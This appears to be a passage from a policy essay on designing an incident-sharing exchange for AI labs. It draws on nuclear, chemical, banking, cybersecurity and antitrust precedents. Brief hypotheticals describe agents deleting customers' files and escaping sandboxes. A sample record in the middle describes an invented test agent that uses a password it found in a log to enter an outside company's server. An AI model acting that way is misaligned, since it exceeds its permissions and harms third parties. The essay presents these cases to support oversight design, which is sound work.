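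Firms that polluted heavily for their size and industry were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. Once the programme began, its members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared each firm with its own earlier record, but this comparison relied on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the programme failed to speed up its members' progress than that it slowed them down.

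King and Lenox suggest that membership worked as a smoke screen. If every member can display the same badge, campaigners and customers find it harder to tell careful companies from careless ones, and the careless ones can relax. An incident exchange could have the same effect if labs advertised their membership and outsiders couldn't tell which labs were contributing.

### Why pollution and accidents gave different results

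Dirty firms might have joined because they already found it hard to cut pollution, in which case a simple comparison would make that difficulty look like an effect of the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this bias by using factors that made a firm more likely to join but shouldn't directly affect pollution at the plant they were studying, such as the characteristics of the firm's other plants. For instance, local pressure on a plant in New Jersey might persuade a company to join but wouldn't itself make the company's Louisiana plant cleaner.

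Gamper-Rabindran and Finger examined 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so members had lost roughly four years' progress. The exact figure is uncertain, because an earlier draft covering 2,735 plants, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, put the effect on pollution per employee between a 2% fall and a 12% rise. Neither version gives much evidence that the programme made plants cleaner.

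The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), found more encouraging results for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, they studied 2,963 plants over the same years and counted accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 of these accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3%.

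That estimate depends heavily on the correction for differences between firms that joined and firms that didn't. The slides for Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* give raw rates of 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year among members and 1.12 among non-members. If the estimate is right, members would have had about 4.3 without the programme, nearly four times the rate at other plants. The result was also statistically significant only at the loosest of the usual thresholds. A second method, which matched members' plants with similar ones outside the programme, found a reduction of just 0.66. The programme probably prevented some accidents, but the number is very uncertain.

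Finger and Gamper-Rabindran think companies responded to their own costs. An accident can bring lawsuits and higher insurance premiums, and managers can prevent many accidents by paying closer attention. Cutting pollution often requires expensive new equipment, and the law didn't restrict some of the chemicals at all. Executives from leading firms also put some pressure on laggards by challenging them at Responsible Care's regional meetings. Such pressure may be enough when the safer choice also saves money.

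Labs would probably behave the same way. They would need little encouragement to adopt a fix that stopped their agents from deleting customers' files, but a lesson that delayed a profitable release by two months would be much harder to enforce.

### What outside certification changed

In 1996 Responsible Care tried to make its promises easier to trust by starting to have people from other chemical companies review each member's procedures, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014). These reviews weren't audits and didn't identify breaches of the law. In 1998 a campaign group contacted member plants and found that only a quarter were willing and able to share information that the programme required them to make public.

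From 2005, each member had to hire an independent certifier. Members had to earn their first certificate by the end of 2007 and renew it every three years. Researchers could then compare members with non-members before and after the change.

Two studies found no clear benefit from third-party certification. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) followed 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010 and detected no significant change in the likelihood or severity of accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) reached the same conclusion about emissions at 821 plants. Serious accidents are rare, so the first study could have missed a modest improvement, but emissions change every year and are easier to measure.

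One possible reason is that certifiers examined management practices, and a company can have excellent procedures but still choose not to buy cleaner equipment. Another possible reason is that the programme could do little more to reduce accidents. The 2014 draft found that members had no significant advantage over similar non-members between 1995 and 2010, perhaps because the rest of the industry had caught up.

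In an incident exchange, auditors should test results as well as procedures. An auditor could confirm that a lab has an incident policy, a reporting form and a trained committee without discovering that the committee never saw the year's worst incident.

### Sanctions or industry structure?

INPO and Responsible Care differed in almost every way that might matter.

| | INPO | Responsible Care before 2005 |
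|---|---|---|
| Members | 22 companies today | 130 firms in 1990, 160 in 1996 |
| Who checked them | INPO's staff and people from other plants, on site | The companies themselves, with peer reviews from 1996 |
| Competition between members | Limited by regulation for much of INPO's history | Strong in many products |
| How an accident hurt the others | Shared liability and the threat of tighter regulation | Mainly a worse public reputation |
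| Backstops | The NRC and a mutual insurer | None built into the programme |

King and Lenox favour sanctions as the explanation, arguing that self-regulation may need well-informed outsiders who can punish members that cheat. King later took a similar view in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, which argues that effective programmes rely on the threat of regulation or pressure from campaign groups, and also need impartial checks.

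The other explanation is that nuclear companies were easier to organise. There were few of them, they ran similar reactors, and most couldn't take one another's customers. They also had a strong reason to care about the worst plant in the country, because their executives believed an accident at any plant could ruin them all. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), named for that belief, draws on more than a hundred interviews to describe how INPO helped transform an industry whose safety practices had been appalling.

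The evidence is too limited to distinguish between these explanations. It comes from two industries, and INPO had both the sanctions and the helpful structure. Nor can anyone measure INPO's effect by comparing members with non-members, because every plant is a member. Plants did become much safer and more reliable, but that could also be because the NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and because plants earn more money when they run without breakdowns.

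Power companies now compete in some parts of the country, and INPO says they still value sharing what they learn. If so, limited competition may have helped INPO get started without being essential to keeping it going. The certification studies suggest that outside checks achieve little on their own. The designers of an incident exchange can't choose how many leading labs there are or stop them from competing, but they can choose what happens to a lab that hides an incident. So they should build in sanctions, even though nobody has proved that sanctions made the difference.

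### Whether labs share one another's fate

Nuclear companies share a fate partly because of the law. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors must help to pay. AI labs have no such obligation. If one lab's agent wipes a hospital's records, the other labs owe the hospital nothing, and one of them might win the hospital's next contract.

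They could still suffer if the public or the government blamed the whole industry. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* measured this effect in the chemical industry. An accident at one firm harmed other firms more after a major crisis in the industry, and less after the industry set up its new safety institution. For AI there are only anecdotes so far, such as the White House's response to the visa applications.

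Barnett and King's result also suggests that if an exchange convinces people the industry is dealing with its problems, each lab will have less to fear from a rival's accident and less reason to press that rival to improve. Responsible Care may have protected its members' reputations in this way without making their plants any cleaner.

Labs could create some of the missing liability themselves, for example by forming a mutual insurer that covers part of each member's losses from serious incidents. Each lab would then help pay for its rivals' failures, which would give it a financial reason to want those failures reported and fixed. The largest labs might refuse to join, since they can afford to bear their own losses and would contribute the most.

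### What could serve as a backstop

No American agency licenses AI models as the NRC licenses reactors, so none could shut down a model after a bad inspection the way the NRC shut down Peach Bottom. The White House accord is voluntary. A government could still refuse to buy from a lab that an exchange had caught hiding serious incidents. Banks, hospitals and other large customers could put a similar condition in their contracts.

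An insurer would have less power over labs than over nuclear plants, because American law requires nuclear companies to carry insurance but lets labs go without it. Insurers also have decades of records about power stations and very few about AI agents. They could gain power if customers began requiring labs to carry insurance, which would also give insurers good reason to ask for an exchange's inspection results.

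The game from earlier shows how large a penalty a backstop would need to add. The leading lab saved 3 by withholding its records and lost only 2 if the exchange expelled it. Suppose a backstop also imposes a penalty of P whenever the operator proves that the lab has hidden serious incidents. If the operator's chance of catching the lab is d, the lab shares when

d × (2 + P) ≥ 3.

If the chance of discovering an incident inside an internal test is 40%, P must be at least 5.5. If the lab keeps no logs and the chance falls to 15%, P must be at least 18, which is six times what the lab saves in a year by withholding.

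This penalty should be for hiding an incident rather than for having one. If an insurer raised the leading lab's premium by 0.5 a year because of the incidents it reported, sharing would cost the lab 3.5, exactly what it gains from the other members' records, so it would have no reason to take part. An insurer could avoid this by basing premiums on how well a lab investigates and fixes its problems, and by refusing to pay claims for incidents the lab knew about but didn't report.

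A regulator could cause the same trouble by fining labs for everything they shared. INPO's practice is a better model. The operator would first remind a lab of anything the law required it to report, and would tell the regulator only if the lab still did not report it. The Davis-Besse case is a reason to have more than one backstop, because an official may be reluctant to punish a company the government depends on.

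### Whether rivals would inspect one another fairly

A nuclear engineer who visits another company's plant can learn how it maintains its pumps but can't use that knowledge to take its customers. But an AI researcher who inspects a rival lab might see how it trains its models, which unreleased products it is testing and which staff might be worth hiring, and even an honest researcher would remember this back at their own lab.

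With so few labs, the same rivals would also inspect each other often, which could bias the inspections. Suppose each lab has one inspection a year, by a team that includes people from two of its rivals. Among six labs, any particular rival would be on the team in two years out of five. Among 22 members, it would be about one year in ten. Labs might go easy on a rival that was about to inspect them, or be unfairly harsh on one that was about to release a better model.

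OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025, but they didn't have to share their internal logs, and they didn't give each other scores that could affect their insurance.

An exchange could reduce these risks by having its own permanent staff lead each inspection and decide the score. Specialists on loan from labs could advise on narrow questions, such as whether a sandbox was secure, after agreeing not to work on competing products for a time. The inspectors would need to see logs, alerts and incident files, but seldom the details of how a lab had trained its model. A lab could object to an inspector with a clear conflict of interest, but not on the grounds of expertise alone.

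The exchange could also copy INPO's closed ranking by showing chief executives what proportion of each lab's known serious incidents the lab had reported before anyone else found them, and how quickly it had made the compulsory fixes. A lab that was first to report nine of its ten known serious incidents would score 90% on the first measure. The exchange shouldn't rank labs by their number of incidents, because that would reward those that reported the fewest. A lab that hid its incidents well enough could still score 100%, so the ranking would be only as reliable as the audits used to find them.

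## Design the incident record and choose who runs the exchange

A lab's first notes on an incident may name the customer, the unreleased model and the engineer who missed an alert. To fix the same flaw, another lab needs to know what the model did and which safeguard failed, but it needs almost none of those names. Somebody has to turn the notes into a record that includes the useful facts and reveals as little else as possible. Banks, security teams and online platforms have each found a different way to do this.

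### How banks pool their losses

Banks exchange records of operational losses through an association called ORX. Operational losses are money lost through failed processes, people or systems, or through outside events. Examples include employee fraud and fines for misleading customers. ORX's *Global Banking Loss Data Service* lists more than 80 participating banks and over a million losses.

*Operational Risk Reporting Standards* (Laycock, 2011; revised by ORX in 2012) sets out the method in detail. Banks had to report every loss of €20,000 or more, using standard codes for the line of business, type of event, product, process and country. For losses of €10 million or more, they also reported as many as three alleged causes, the legal jurisdiction, the type of claimant and the bank's own role. Losses with the same underlying cause were combined into one record, so a single wrong price that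 affected hundreds of trades counted once. ORX's *Banking Operational Risk Reporting Standards* (2025) keeps most of these categories and adds a common list of causes.

ORX tested the data before releasing it. If a record looked wrong, the accounting firm PwC contacted the bank that had sent it and passed the answer to ORX. ORX's quality working group then decided whether the data was fit to publish. Each bank also had to review its data once a year with help from someone independent, who could come from another department of the same bank.

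Several rules made it harder for banks to recognise one another. A bank reported the country where it lost the money, but the other banks saw only a region with enough members to hide which bank it was. A new member's old losses would have stood out if added alone, so ORX added historical data only in batches from at least four banks. A bank that left couldn't withdraw its records, partly because the others could have identified it by seeing which losses had disappeared.

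An incident exchange could copy the standard codes and the checks, but not the threshold, because a near miss may cost nothing. ORX's timetable would also be too slow. Banks submitted their data for the first quarter of 2012 between 21 May and 1 June, so a loss in early January took more than four months to reach the pool. The delay hardly matters to a bank estimating how much capital it needs, but a lab may release several models in that time.

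The codes also show more about how often something goes wrong than about how it happened. ORX's *Cyber Operational Risk Reporting Standards* come closer to what labs need because they include categories for the attacker, the type of attack and the controls that failed.

### Who may see a record

FS-ISAC, the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center, circulates warnings about cyberattacks and fraud among financial firms. Under FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules*, every item carries one of four colours from a scheme called the Traffic Light Protocol:

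- Red information is only for the recipients that the source names.
- Amber information may go to staff at member firms who need it, and to contractors who have agreed to keep it confidential.
- Green information may also go to peers and trusted government partners, but not through public channels.
- White information may go to anyone, subject to copyright.

Anything without a colour counts as amber. When a firm submits a warning, FS-ISAC's software confirms who sent it and extracts technical clues, such as the address of an attacker's server. Analysts assess the submission, and FS-ISAC issues an alert that doesn't name the source unless the source agrees. Firms that leave must still keep red and amber information to themselves.

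FS-ISAC generally keeps regulators out of its members' channels and passes members' information to government partners only with the source's explicit permission. It runs a separate forum, CERES, for central banks and regulators. Small American banks and credit unions can choose to receive only critical alerts, an arrangement that could suit small AI developers.

Suppose a lab finds a flaw that lets its agents escape from a sandbox program that several labs use. It could mark the first warning red and address it to the security chiefs of those labs. The record could turn amber once the labs had protected themselves, and green once the program's maker had fixed the flaw. The operator should be able to overrule the lab's choice of colour. Otherwise, a lab could meet its duty to report by marking every serious incident red and naming a single recipient.

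The colours control who sees a record but not how they use it, so an exchange would still need limits on use like those in the labs' existing agreement.

### Matching material without passing it on

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) lets online platforms compare material they would rather not send one another. When a member finds a terrorist video, it can add the file's digital fingerprint, or hash, to a shared database. Other members hash what their users upload and look for matches. In 2024, the database covered 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts (GIFCT, 2025). GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) lists Anthropic among seven companies that joined in 2025.

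Outsiders can't tell from a hash whether the material behind it belongs in the database. Just Security's *GIFCT possibly the most important acronym you've never heard of* found, when the database was smaller, that 72% of the hashes came under "glorification of terrorist acts", one of the vaguest categories, and that neither regulators nor researchers could review the content behind them. If one company mislabels a news report, other platforms may remove it too. In a joint letter, the human rights group WITNESS (2020) and 14 other organisations criticised the lack of transparency and of any remedy for wrongful removals. The Counter Extremism Project campaigned for governments to regulate the platforms, but its *GIFCT Webinar Reveals Little About Use of Hashing Database* made a similar complaint about secrecy and added that the industry controlled and paid for GIFCT.

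GIFCT has responded to some of this. Its staff took over the database from the member companies (GIFCT, 2022), and in 2023 it held workshops to persuade more members to label hashes and comment on them (GIFCT, 2024). The Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* credits GIFCT with human rights reviews, an advisory body and regular public reports. Such reports can show how the database is growing, but not whether a particular video should be in it.

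The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) works against child sexual abuse images. Its *All-time hash data* explains that its own staff look at and grade every image or video, and that a separate team reviews their assessments. IWF staff assessed 514,831 items in 2025. An incident exchange should likewise have its own analysts examine the evidence before a record goes out, even if members never see that evidence.

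Hashes would have limited use between labs. They could show that the same malicious file had reached several labs, but an ordinary hash changes completely if someone alters one character, so it would miss a reworded jailbreak. Hashes also hide short facts poorly. If a lab shared the hash of a customer's name, a rival could hash every likely customer's name and find the match. A test that other labs can run is a better way to share a model's behaviour, because it reproduces the behaviour without revealing the original logs.

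### Why six labs can't hide in a crowd

The labs' existing agreement began with six members. If all six are equally likely to have had an incident, an outsider who guesses the source of a record with no clues will be right one time in six. If the record mentions a tool that only two of the labs offer, the guess will be right half the time. In a pool of 100 banks, slightly larger than ORX's, a blind guess is right one time in 100, and a detail that fits a third of the banks still leaves about 33 candidates.

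Members can guess which lab a record came from better than outsiders can, because they know which incidents were their own. A lab's blind guess about another lab's record is right one time in five. If a detail fits only two labs, each can identify the other's record with certainty.

Details that are harmless on their own can together identify a lab. Suppose each detail fits half the members and the details are unrelated. With six labs, three details give about an even chance that only the true source fits them all. With 100 banks, it takes seven details to reach about the same chance.

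Removing details doesn't hide which lab submitted a record if one lab has most of the incidents. In the earlier example, where the leading lab supplied two-thirds of the records, a reader who always guessed that lab would be right two times in three. ORX's rule of four would also work badly, since a record might have to wait until four of the six labs had something to report.

The operator should not give each lab a permanent code name. If "Lab C" later described one of its incidents in public, anyone could attribute all its earlier records to that lab.

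An exchange between leading labs therefore shouldn't promise anonymity. It should still remove names, which makes a leaked record less damaging and gives journalists and lawyers less to quote. But when deciding what to report, a lab should assume that its rivals will identify it as the source. The exchange will have to protect the lab mainly by restricting what rivals can do with the record. The operator needs to know the source to enforce the duty to report. It can limit how many people know by having a few staff handle contact with the labs, much as PwC did for ORX, although the other analysts could often guess.

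### A sample record

In this invented incident, an agent that a lab is testing finds a password in a log file and uses it to get into another company's server. The lab reports the full facts to the operator, which releases a less specific version to members.

| Field | Filed with the operator | Released to members |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Lab's name and a contact | Nothing |
| Date | 3 February, 02:10 | First half of the year |
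| Setting | Internal test of a named, unreleased model | Internal test |
| System | Model version, tools and permissions | Agent with a command line and internet access |
| Task | Full instructions | Repair a faulty program |
| Behaviour | Complete log | Found a password in a log file and used it to enter an outside company's server |
| Reporting trigger | Used credentials that nobody had given it | The same |
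| Frequency | 36 of 12,000 runs | About 0.3% of runs (likely range 0.2% to 0.4%) |
| Harm | Company's name; 40 files read, none changed | Read an outsider's files; no known damage |
| Detection | Network alert after 50 minutes | Automated alert within an hour |
| Failed safeguard | Exact gap in the network filter | Type of filter at once; exact gap after 30 days |
| Cause | Full analysis, including how the lab trained the model | Analysis without the training method |
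| Fix | What the lab changed, and the results of a retest | The same |
| Test for other labs | Similar task with a fake password planted in a log | The same |
| Colour | Red for 30 days, then amber | The same |

The operator can generalise the date, model, setting and scale of the testing without removing much that a lab needs to fix the flaw. But members can then no longer see patterns, such as whether newer models misbehave more often. The operator can restore some of this information by analysing the full records and publishing only the trends. It should give an uncertainty range with each rate, because 3 cases in 1,000 runs and 36 in 12,000 are both 0.3%, but the second figure is much more reliable.

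The lab could wait 30 days to share the exact gap in the filter, as proposed earlier for technical details. Other labs with the same gap would stay exposed during the delay, but naming the type of filter immediately would let them start checking their own.

The operator should withhold the complete logs, the training method, and the names of customers and victims. Leaving out the training method is a real drawback, because the method may have caused the incident. For example, the lab may have rewarded the model for finishing tasks without penalising it for breaking rules. The operator could privately ask the other labs whether they train their models similarly, and send a specific warning to those that do.

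An incident record should always be specific about the behaviour, the type of safeguard that failed, the cause and the test. If a lab can't hide its identity without making one of these vague, the exchange should keep the detail and accept that other labs will identify the source.

The lab can leave the cause blank in its first notice and fill it in later. ORX lets banks correct old records. An incident exchange should also allow corrections but keep the earlier versions, so that a lab can't quietly tone down its account.

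Before releasing a record, the operator should give the lab a short time, perhaps two working days, to point out mistakes and identifying details. The lab shouldn't have a veto. In an emergency, the operator should send a brief warning first and settle the wording of the full record afterwards.

### How the US government's exchange shrank

In 2016, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) launched Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service that automatically passes technical signs of cyberattacks between companies and government bodies. An early audit by the Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General (2022) found that participation had grown in 2019 and 2020 but that the quality of the information had improved little.

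The watchdog's next audit, in September 2024, found that the number of participants fell from 304 to 135 between 2020 and 2022 and the number of indicators fell by 93%, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) reports later figures.

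| Year | Participants | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

According to the 2024 audit, CISA lost participants partly because it hadn't planned how to recruit and keep them. FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* adds that CISA stopped promoting AIS in May 2022 without explanation, and that at least one major organisation found the service only through its own research. But participation had already halved by 2021, so the pause in promotion can't have caused most of the fall.

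Nearly all of the collapse in volume between 2021 and 2022, however, happened because one federal agency stopped sharing over unspecified security concerns about moving data into AIS. That agency had supplied about 9 million indicators.

The recovery in 2024 also depended on a single source. A cybersecurity platform that joined in March of that year supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the federal one. The total recovered even though AIS still had only 87 participants from outside the federal government, compared with 252 in 2020.

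AIS cost about $1 million a month to run. In September 2025 CISA had no settled plan for the service's future, though it told the watchdog that it didn't intend to close it soon. A year later CISA dropped other free services because of its workload (Geller, 2026, *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators*). In October it began a year-long review of what it offers while rebuilding after staffing cuts (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*). The legal protections for firms that share such information were due to lapse on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renewed them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

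### Who should run the exchange

The operator will hold the labs' most damaging secrets and will sometimes have to accuse one of them of hiding an incident. Four kinds of organisation could fill this role.

| | Trade association | Independent non-profit | Commercial vendor | Public body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | High among labs, lower outside | Must earn it from both | Depends on its contract and record | High among some outsiders; labs may fear penalties |
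| Funding | Members' fees | Fees and grants | Subscriptions | Taxes |
| Technical skill | Can borrow members' experts | Must compete with labs for staff | Good at software, less certain on AI safety | Limited by public pay and staffing cuts |
| Conflicts of interest | Members supervise their own enforcer | Donors may have stakes in labs | Gains by selling access widely | May also regulate labs or buy from them |
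| If a large funder leaves | Weak if one lab pays most | Can survive with capped fees and a reserve | May close or sell the service | No lab can cut its budget, but politicians can |

A trade association would be the quickest to set up, because labs would trust a body they controlled. But the labs could also stop it from acting against them, much as British lenders' trade bodies could block changes to their reciprocity rules. A separate organisation would have the same problem if member companies ran it, as they do at GIFCT. GIFCT has an independent advisory committee, but technology companies sit on its operating board, which YouTube chaired in 2025.

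A commercial vendor would have a reason to let in customers that contribute nothing, as the American credit bureaus do. It might also sell security services to the labs whose reports it was checking. A vendor could still supply the software or carry messages, as PwC did for ORX, without deciding who had broken the rules.

A public body has more authority, but labs might report less to an agency that could punish them. A public body may also lack the right staff. The Record reports that participants in another of CISA's partnerships complained of mismanagement, slow responses to their tips and too few technical experts. Public funding doesn't keep contributors, either. AIS was publicly funded, so no participant could have bankrupted it by leaving, but it lost most of its data when one agency left.

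An independent non-profit is best suited to run the exchange, provided it can investigate incidents itself. It would need engineers who can reproduce a failure and recognise an evasive answer, and enough money to pay them so that they don't leave for a lab. Labs should hold only a minority of its board seats.

Its independence would also depend on who pays. Suppose the exchange costs $12 million a year, about as much as AIS. If one lab pays half and then leaves, the other funders must double their contributions to maintain the budget. Capping each funder's share at a quarter would mean that one departure raises the others' contributions by at most a third. A reserve of $6 million, or six months' spending, would cover the loss of a quarter of the income for two years. That would give the operator time to find new funders and make it harder for a lab to win an argument by threatening to withdraw.

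A new non-profit might take a year or more to hire staff and gain the labs' confidence. The Frontier Model Forum already has legal and technical arrangements for sharing among six labs, so it could host the first records if its members agreed on a date for handing them over. GIFCT's database moved in a similar way from the companies that created it to GIFCT's own staff. Whoever starts the exchange, the contracts should give the exchange ownership of the records so that it can replace a failing operator without losing them.

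## Decide who may join and who may be expelled

Reciprocity works only if the operator can refuse a lab that won't contribute and remove one that stops. But the members are competitors, and American courts may treat their agreement to shut out a rival as a group boycott that breaks the Sherman Act, the country's main antitrust law. Courts condemn a few kinds of boycott automatically, but they judge most membership rules under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Newspapers, estate agents and office-supply shops have gone to court over who could belong to their pools, and the rulings can help an incident exchange write its membership rules.

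### When members could block their competitors

In the 1940s, more than 1,200 newspapers belonged to the Associated Press (AP), a cooperative that collected and distributed news. Each member had to send AP its local news and couldn't sell that news to anyone else. AP made it hard for members' competitors to join, as the U.S. Supreme Court described in *Associated Press v. United States* (1945). The board could admit a newspaper free of charge if the newspaper didn't compete with a member. If a competing member objected, the applicant needed a majority vote of the members and had to pay 10% of everything AP had charged members in the same field since October 1900. For a new morning paper in New York, that came to $1,432,142.73.

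The Court rejected AP's defence that its news wasn't indispensable because other agencies sold news and some papers managed without AP. Newspapers with about 83% of the country's daily circulation had agreed to keep their news from non-members, and a paper without AP's service was likely to be at a disadvantage. The Court upheld an order that stopped members from setting or waiving membership conditions for their own competitors. The order also stopped AP from considering how an applicant would affect competition with existing members.

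AP could still restrict membership on other grounds. The courts did not find its rule that members share news only with one another illegal in itself, and they suspended the rule only until AP reformed its admissions. An incident exchange could therefore probably keep its detailed records for members, as long as the members' rivals had a fair chance to join. Among leading labs, every applicant competes with every member, so no lab should vote on any application.

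### Conditions that the pool didn't need

The most detailed guidance on membership rules comes from *United States v. Realty Multi-List, Inc.* (1980), a Fifth Circuit appeals court ruling about a real estate listing service in Columbus, Georgia. Eight brokers founded the service in 1967. By 1976 it had more than 45 member firms and was the only such service in the county. One member testified that his firm's sales had doubled in the year after it joined. Applicants had to have a favourable credit report and business reputation, keep an office open during normal business hours, and pay $1,000 for a share in the company.

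The judges first considered whether a broker left out of the service could still compete effectively on equal terms. If not, the service had to show that each condition met a genuine need of the pool and went no further than necessary. For the purposes of the appeal, they assumed that the service was powerful enough for this to apply, and all three conditions failed:

- The service had never defined a favourable reputation, and one of its directors testified that each person had to define it for himself.
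- The rule on office hours shut out brokers who worked evenings and weekends, however well they served their clients. The service could instead have regulated the particular conduct that worried it.
- The directors could set the price of a share as high as they liked. An entry fee can cover the cost of adding a member and a fair share of maintaining and developing the service, including reasonable reserves, but no more.

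The service had never used the rule on office hours to turn anyone away, but the judges objected to it having the power to do so. They also rejected a general concern about brokers' competence as a reason to exclude people. Georgia already licensed brokers, so the service had to show why it needed its own checks. The court sent the case back for further proceedings without declaring that the service had broken the law.

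The Eleventh Circuit applied the same reasoning in *Thompson v. Metropolitan Multi-List, Inc.* (1991). Fletcher Thompson, a broker on the south side of Atlanta, couldn't use the Metro listing service because he wouldn't join the Realtors, the trade body whose local branch owned it. He testified that without Metro he spent hours every day driving to see which houses were for sale. He sued with the Empire Real Estate Board, an association that dates from 1939, when the Realtors excluded African Americans. Some brokers couldn't afford to belong to both the Board and the Realtors.

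Metro replied that the Realtors' code of ethics barred brokers from poaching one another's clients and required them to arbitrate disputes. The judges accepted both aims but noted that Metro could impose those two rules itself. They held that the membership condition would be an illegal boycott if Metro had enough market power, and left the lower court to decide whether it had. Florida Realtors' *Thompson Broker* (2025) explains that brokers in Florida, Georgia and Alabama can now use listing services without joining a Realtor association. Inman's *Can you name the 4 states where MLSs can't require members to be Realtors* adds California, where courts reached a similar result under state law in the 1970s.

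An incident exchange should therefore let labs apply without joining the Frontier Model Forum or the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. If the exchange needs one of those bodies' safety rules, it can put the rule in its own contract.

An exchange also cannot always justify rejecting a lab by pointing to another pool. The Justice Department alleged that brokers needed a different service, First Multiple, to compete in north Atlanta, because Metro mainly covered other parts of the city. First Multiple later opened its membership under a consent decree, a settlement that a court approves and can enforce. The proposed SAFE exchange would be a real alternative for a rejected lab only if it held similar records.

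### Members with fewer rights

A pool can also harm a competitor after letting it in. The listing service in *Realcomp II, Ltd. v. Federal Trade Commission* (Sixth Circuit, 2011) had about 14,000 members in Michigan. Discount brokers paid the same fees as other members, but the service kept discount listings out of the data it sent to popular property websites. Between May 2004 and October 2006, discount listings fell from about 1.5% to 0.75% of the service's total.

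A weak housing market might have caused some of that fall. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) therefore compared other cities and found that discount listings averaged 5.6% where services operated without such restrictions and 1.4% where they operated with them. The FTC's own hearing judge thought the statistics inconclusive and dismissed the case, but the commissioners overruled him. The appeals court had to decide only whether substantial evidence supported the commissioners, and it ruled that the evidence did.

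The service's main defence was that people selling through discount brokers were free riding on the other members. The Sixth Circuit disagreed, because those sellers paid their brokers, who paid the service. It agreed with the FTC that traditional brokers were losing money to competition, not to free riders. An exchange that wants to give a lab fewer rights should be able to name the contribution the lab has failed to make.

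A pool could also let each member decide which rivals to supply. The government sued the National Association of Realtors in 2005 over a policy that let brokers keep their listings off the websites of competing online brokers. The association settled in 2008 under a ten-year consent decree that let online brokers show their customers the same listings that traditional brokers could show theirs. No court ruled on whether the old policy was lawful, so the decree is a weaker guide than the judgments. It is still another reason for the operator to overrule a lab that marks a record red to keep it from a particular rival.

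### Expulsion without a hearing

In 1978 a cooperative of about 100 office-supply retailers in the Pacific Northwest expelled Pacific Stationery, a member for 20 years. The cooperative gave it no notice, reasons or hearing. It later said Pacific had failed to report a change of ownership, but Pacific believed the real reason was its own wholesale business. Pacific could still buy from the cooperative at the same prices, but it lost its share of the profits, about $10,000 that year.

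An appeals court held that the expulsion was automatically illegal because Pacific had been given no chance to defend itself. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision, holding that antitrust law doesn't itself require a hearing. The fairness of the procedure doesn't determine whether an expulsion is an illegal boycott. Unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something firms needed to compete, courts should apply the rule of reason. The Court added that a cooperative may reasonably require its members to disclose information, which is encouraging for an exchange built on that duty.

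An exchange should give reasons for an expulsion and allow an appeal anyway. If an expelled lab sues, a written record of the evidence will help to show that it was expelled for hiding incidents and not for competing too well. The exchange should avoid rules like AP's old by-laws, which let the directors fine or suspend a member who had no right to question their decision, and let the members expel a newspaper for any reason they thought sufficient. Members also got an extra vote for directors for every $25 of AP bonds they held, and in 1942, 99 of the 1,247 members held more than half the bonds.

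To expel a lab, the operator could first send it a written charge and the supporting evidence. The lab would have 30 days to answer. Three people who neither work for nor own shares in any lab would then decide the case and give written reasons, and the lab could appeal to an outside arbitrator. The operator should suspend a lab before the hearing only in an emergency, such as when the lab is leaking other members' records.

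### Whether a lab needs the exchange to compete

These precedents matter most if labs can't compete effectively without the exchange. At first they probably could, because a lab can still train and sell models without its rivals' incident records, whereas a broker without listings has few homes to show.

Backstops could change that. If insurers, banks and government departments began to insist on membership, a rejected lab would lose their business however good its models were. This pressure would make labs take the exchange seriously, but it would also lead courts to examine the exchange's rules more closely. These customers could reduce the problem by accepting equivalent evidence from non-members, such as an independent audit of how they handle incidents. The exchange should still write its rules as if membership were essential, because it might become so within a few years.

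Conditions for joining should be ones that an outsider could check. An auditor can confirm that a lab "keeps logs of model actions for two years", but a rival could abuse a condition that is a matter of opinion, such as "the lab takes safety seriously". Fees should also reflect costs. If the exchange had cost $12 million a year for five years, a charge like AP's would make a newcomer pay 10% of $60 million, or $6 million, to join. A defensible entry fee would cover the work of vetting the lab and connecting its systems, perhaps tens of thousands of dollars, and the lab would also make a yearly contribution based on its size.

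### Five applicants

No court has ruled on an exchange like this, so the likely treatment of each applicant is a prediction from cases about other industries.

A small new lab has a strong claim to join because it has a lot to learn and its engineers may notice something that larger labs have missed. Members may object that it will contribute little and guard other members' records badly. A minimum revenue requirement would probably fail, as the rule on office hours did, because it would exclude a whole class of firms to prevent a problem that only some of them would cause. The exchange could ask the lab to show that it is actively developing or running advanced models, since the Fifth Circuit accepted that a pool may want members who can contribute. The lab should also meet the same security standard and reporting threshold as everyone else.

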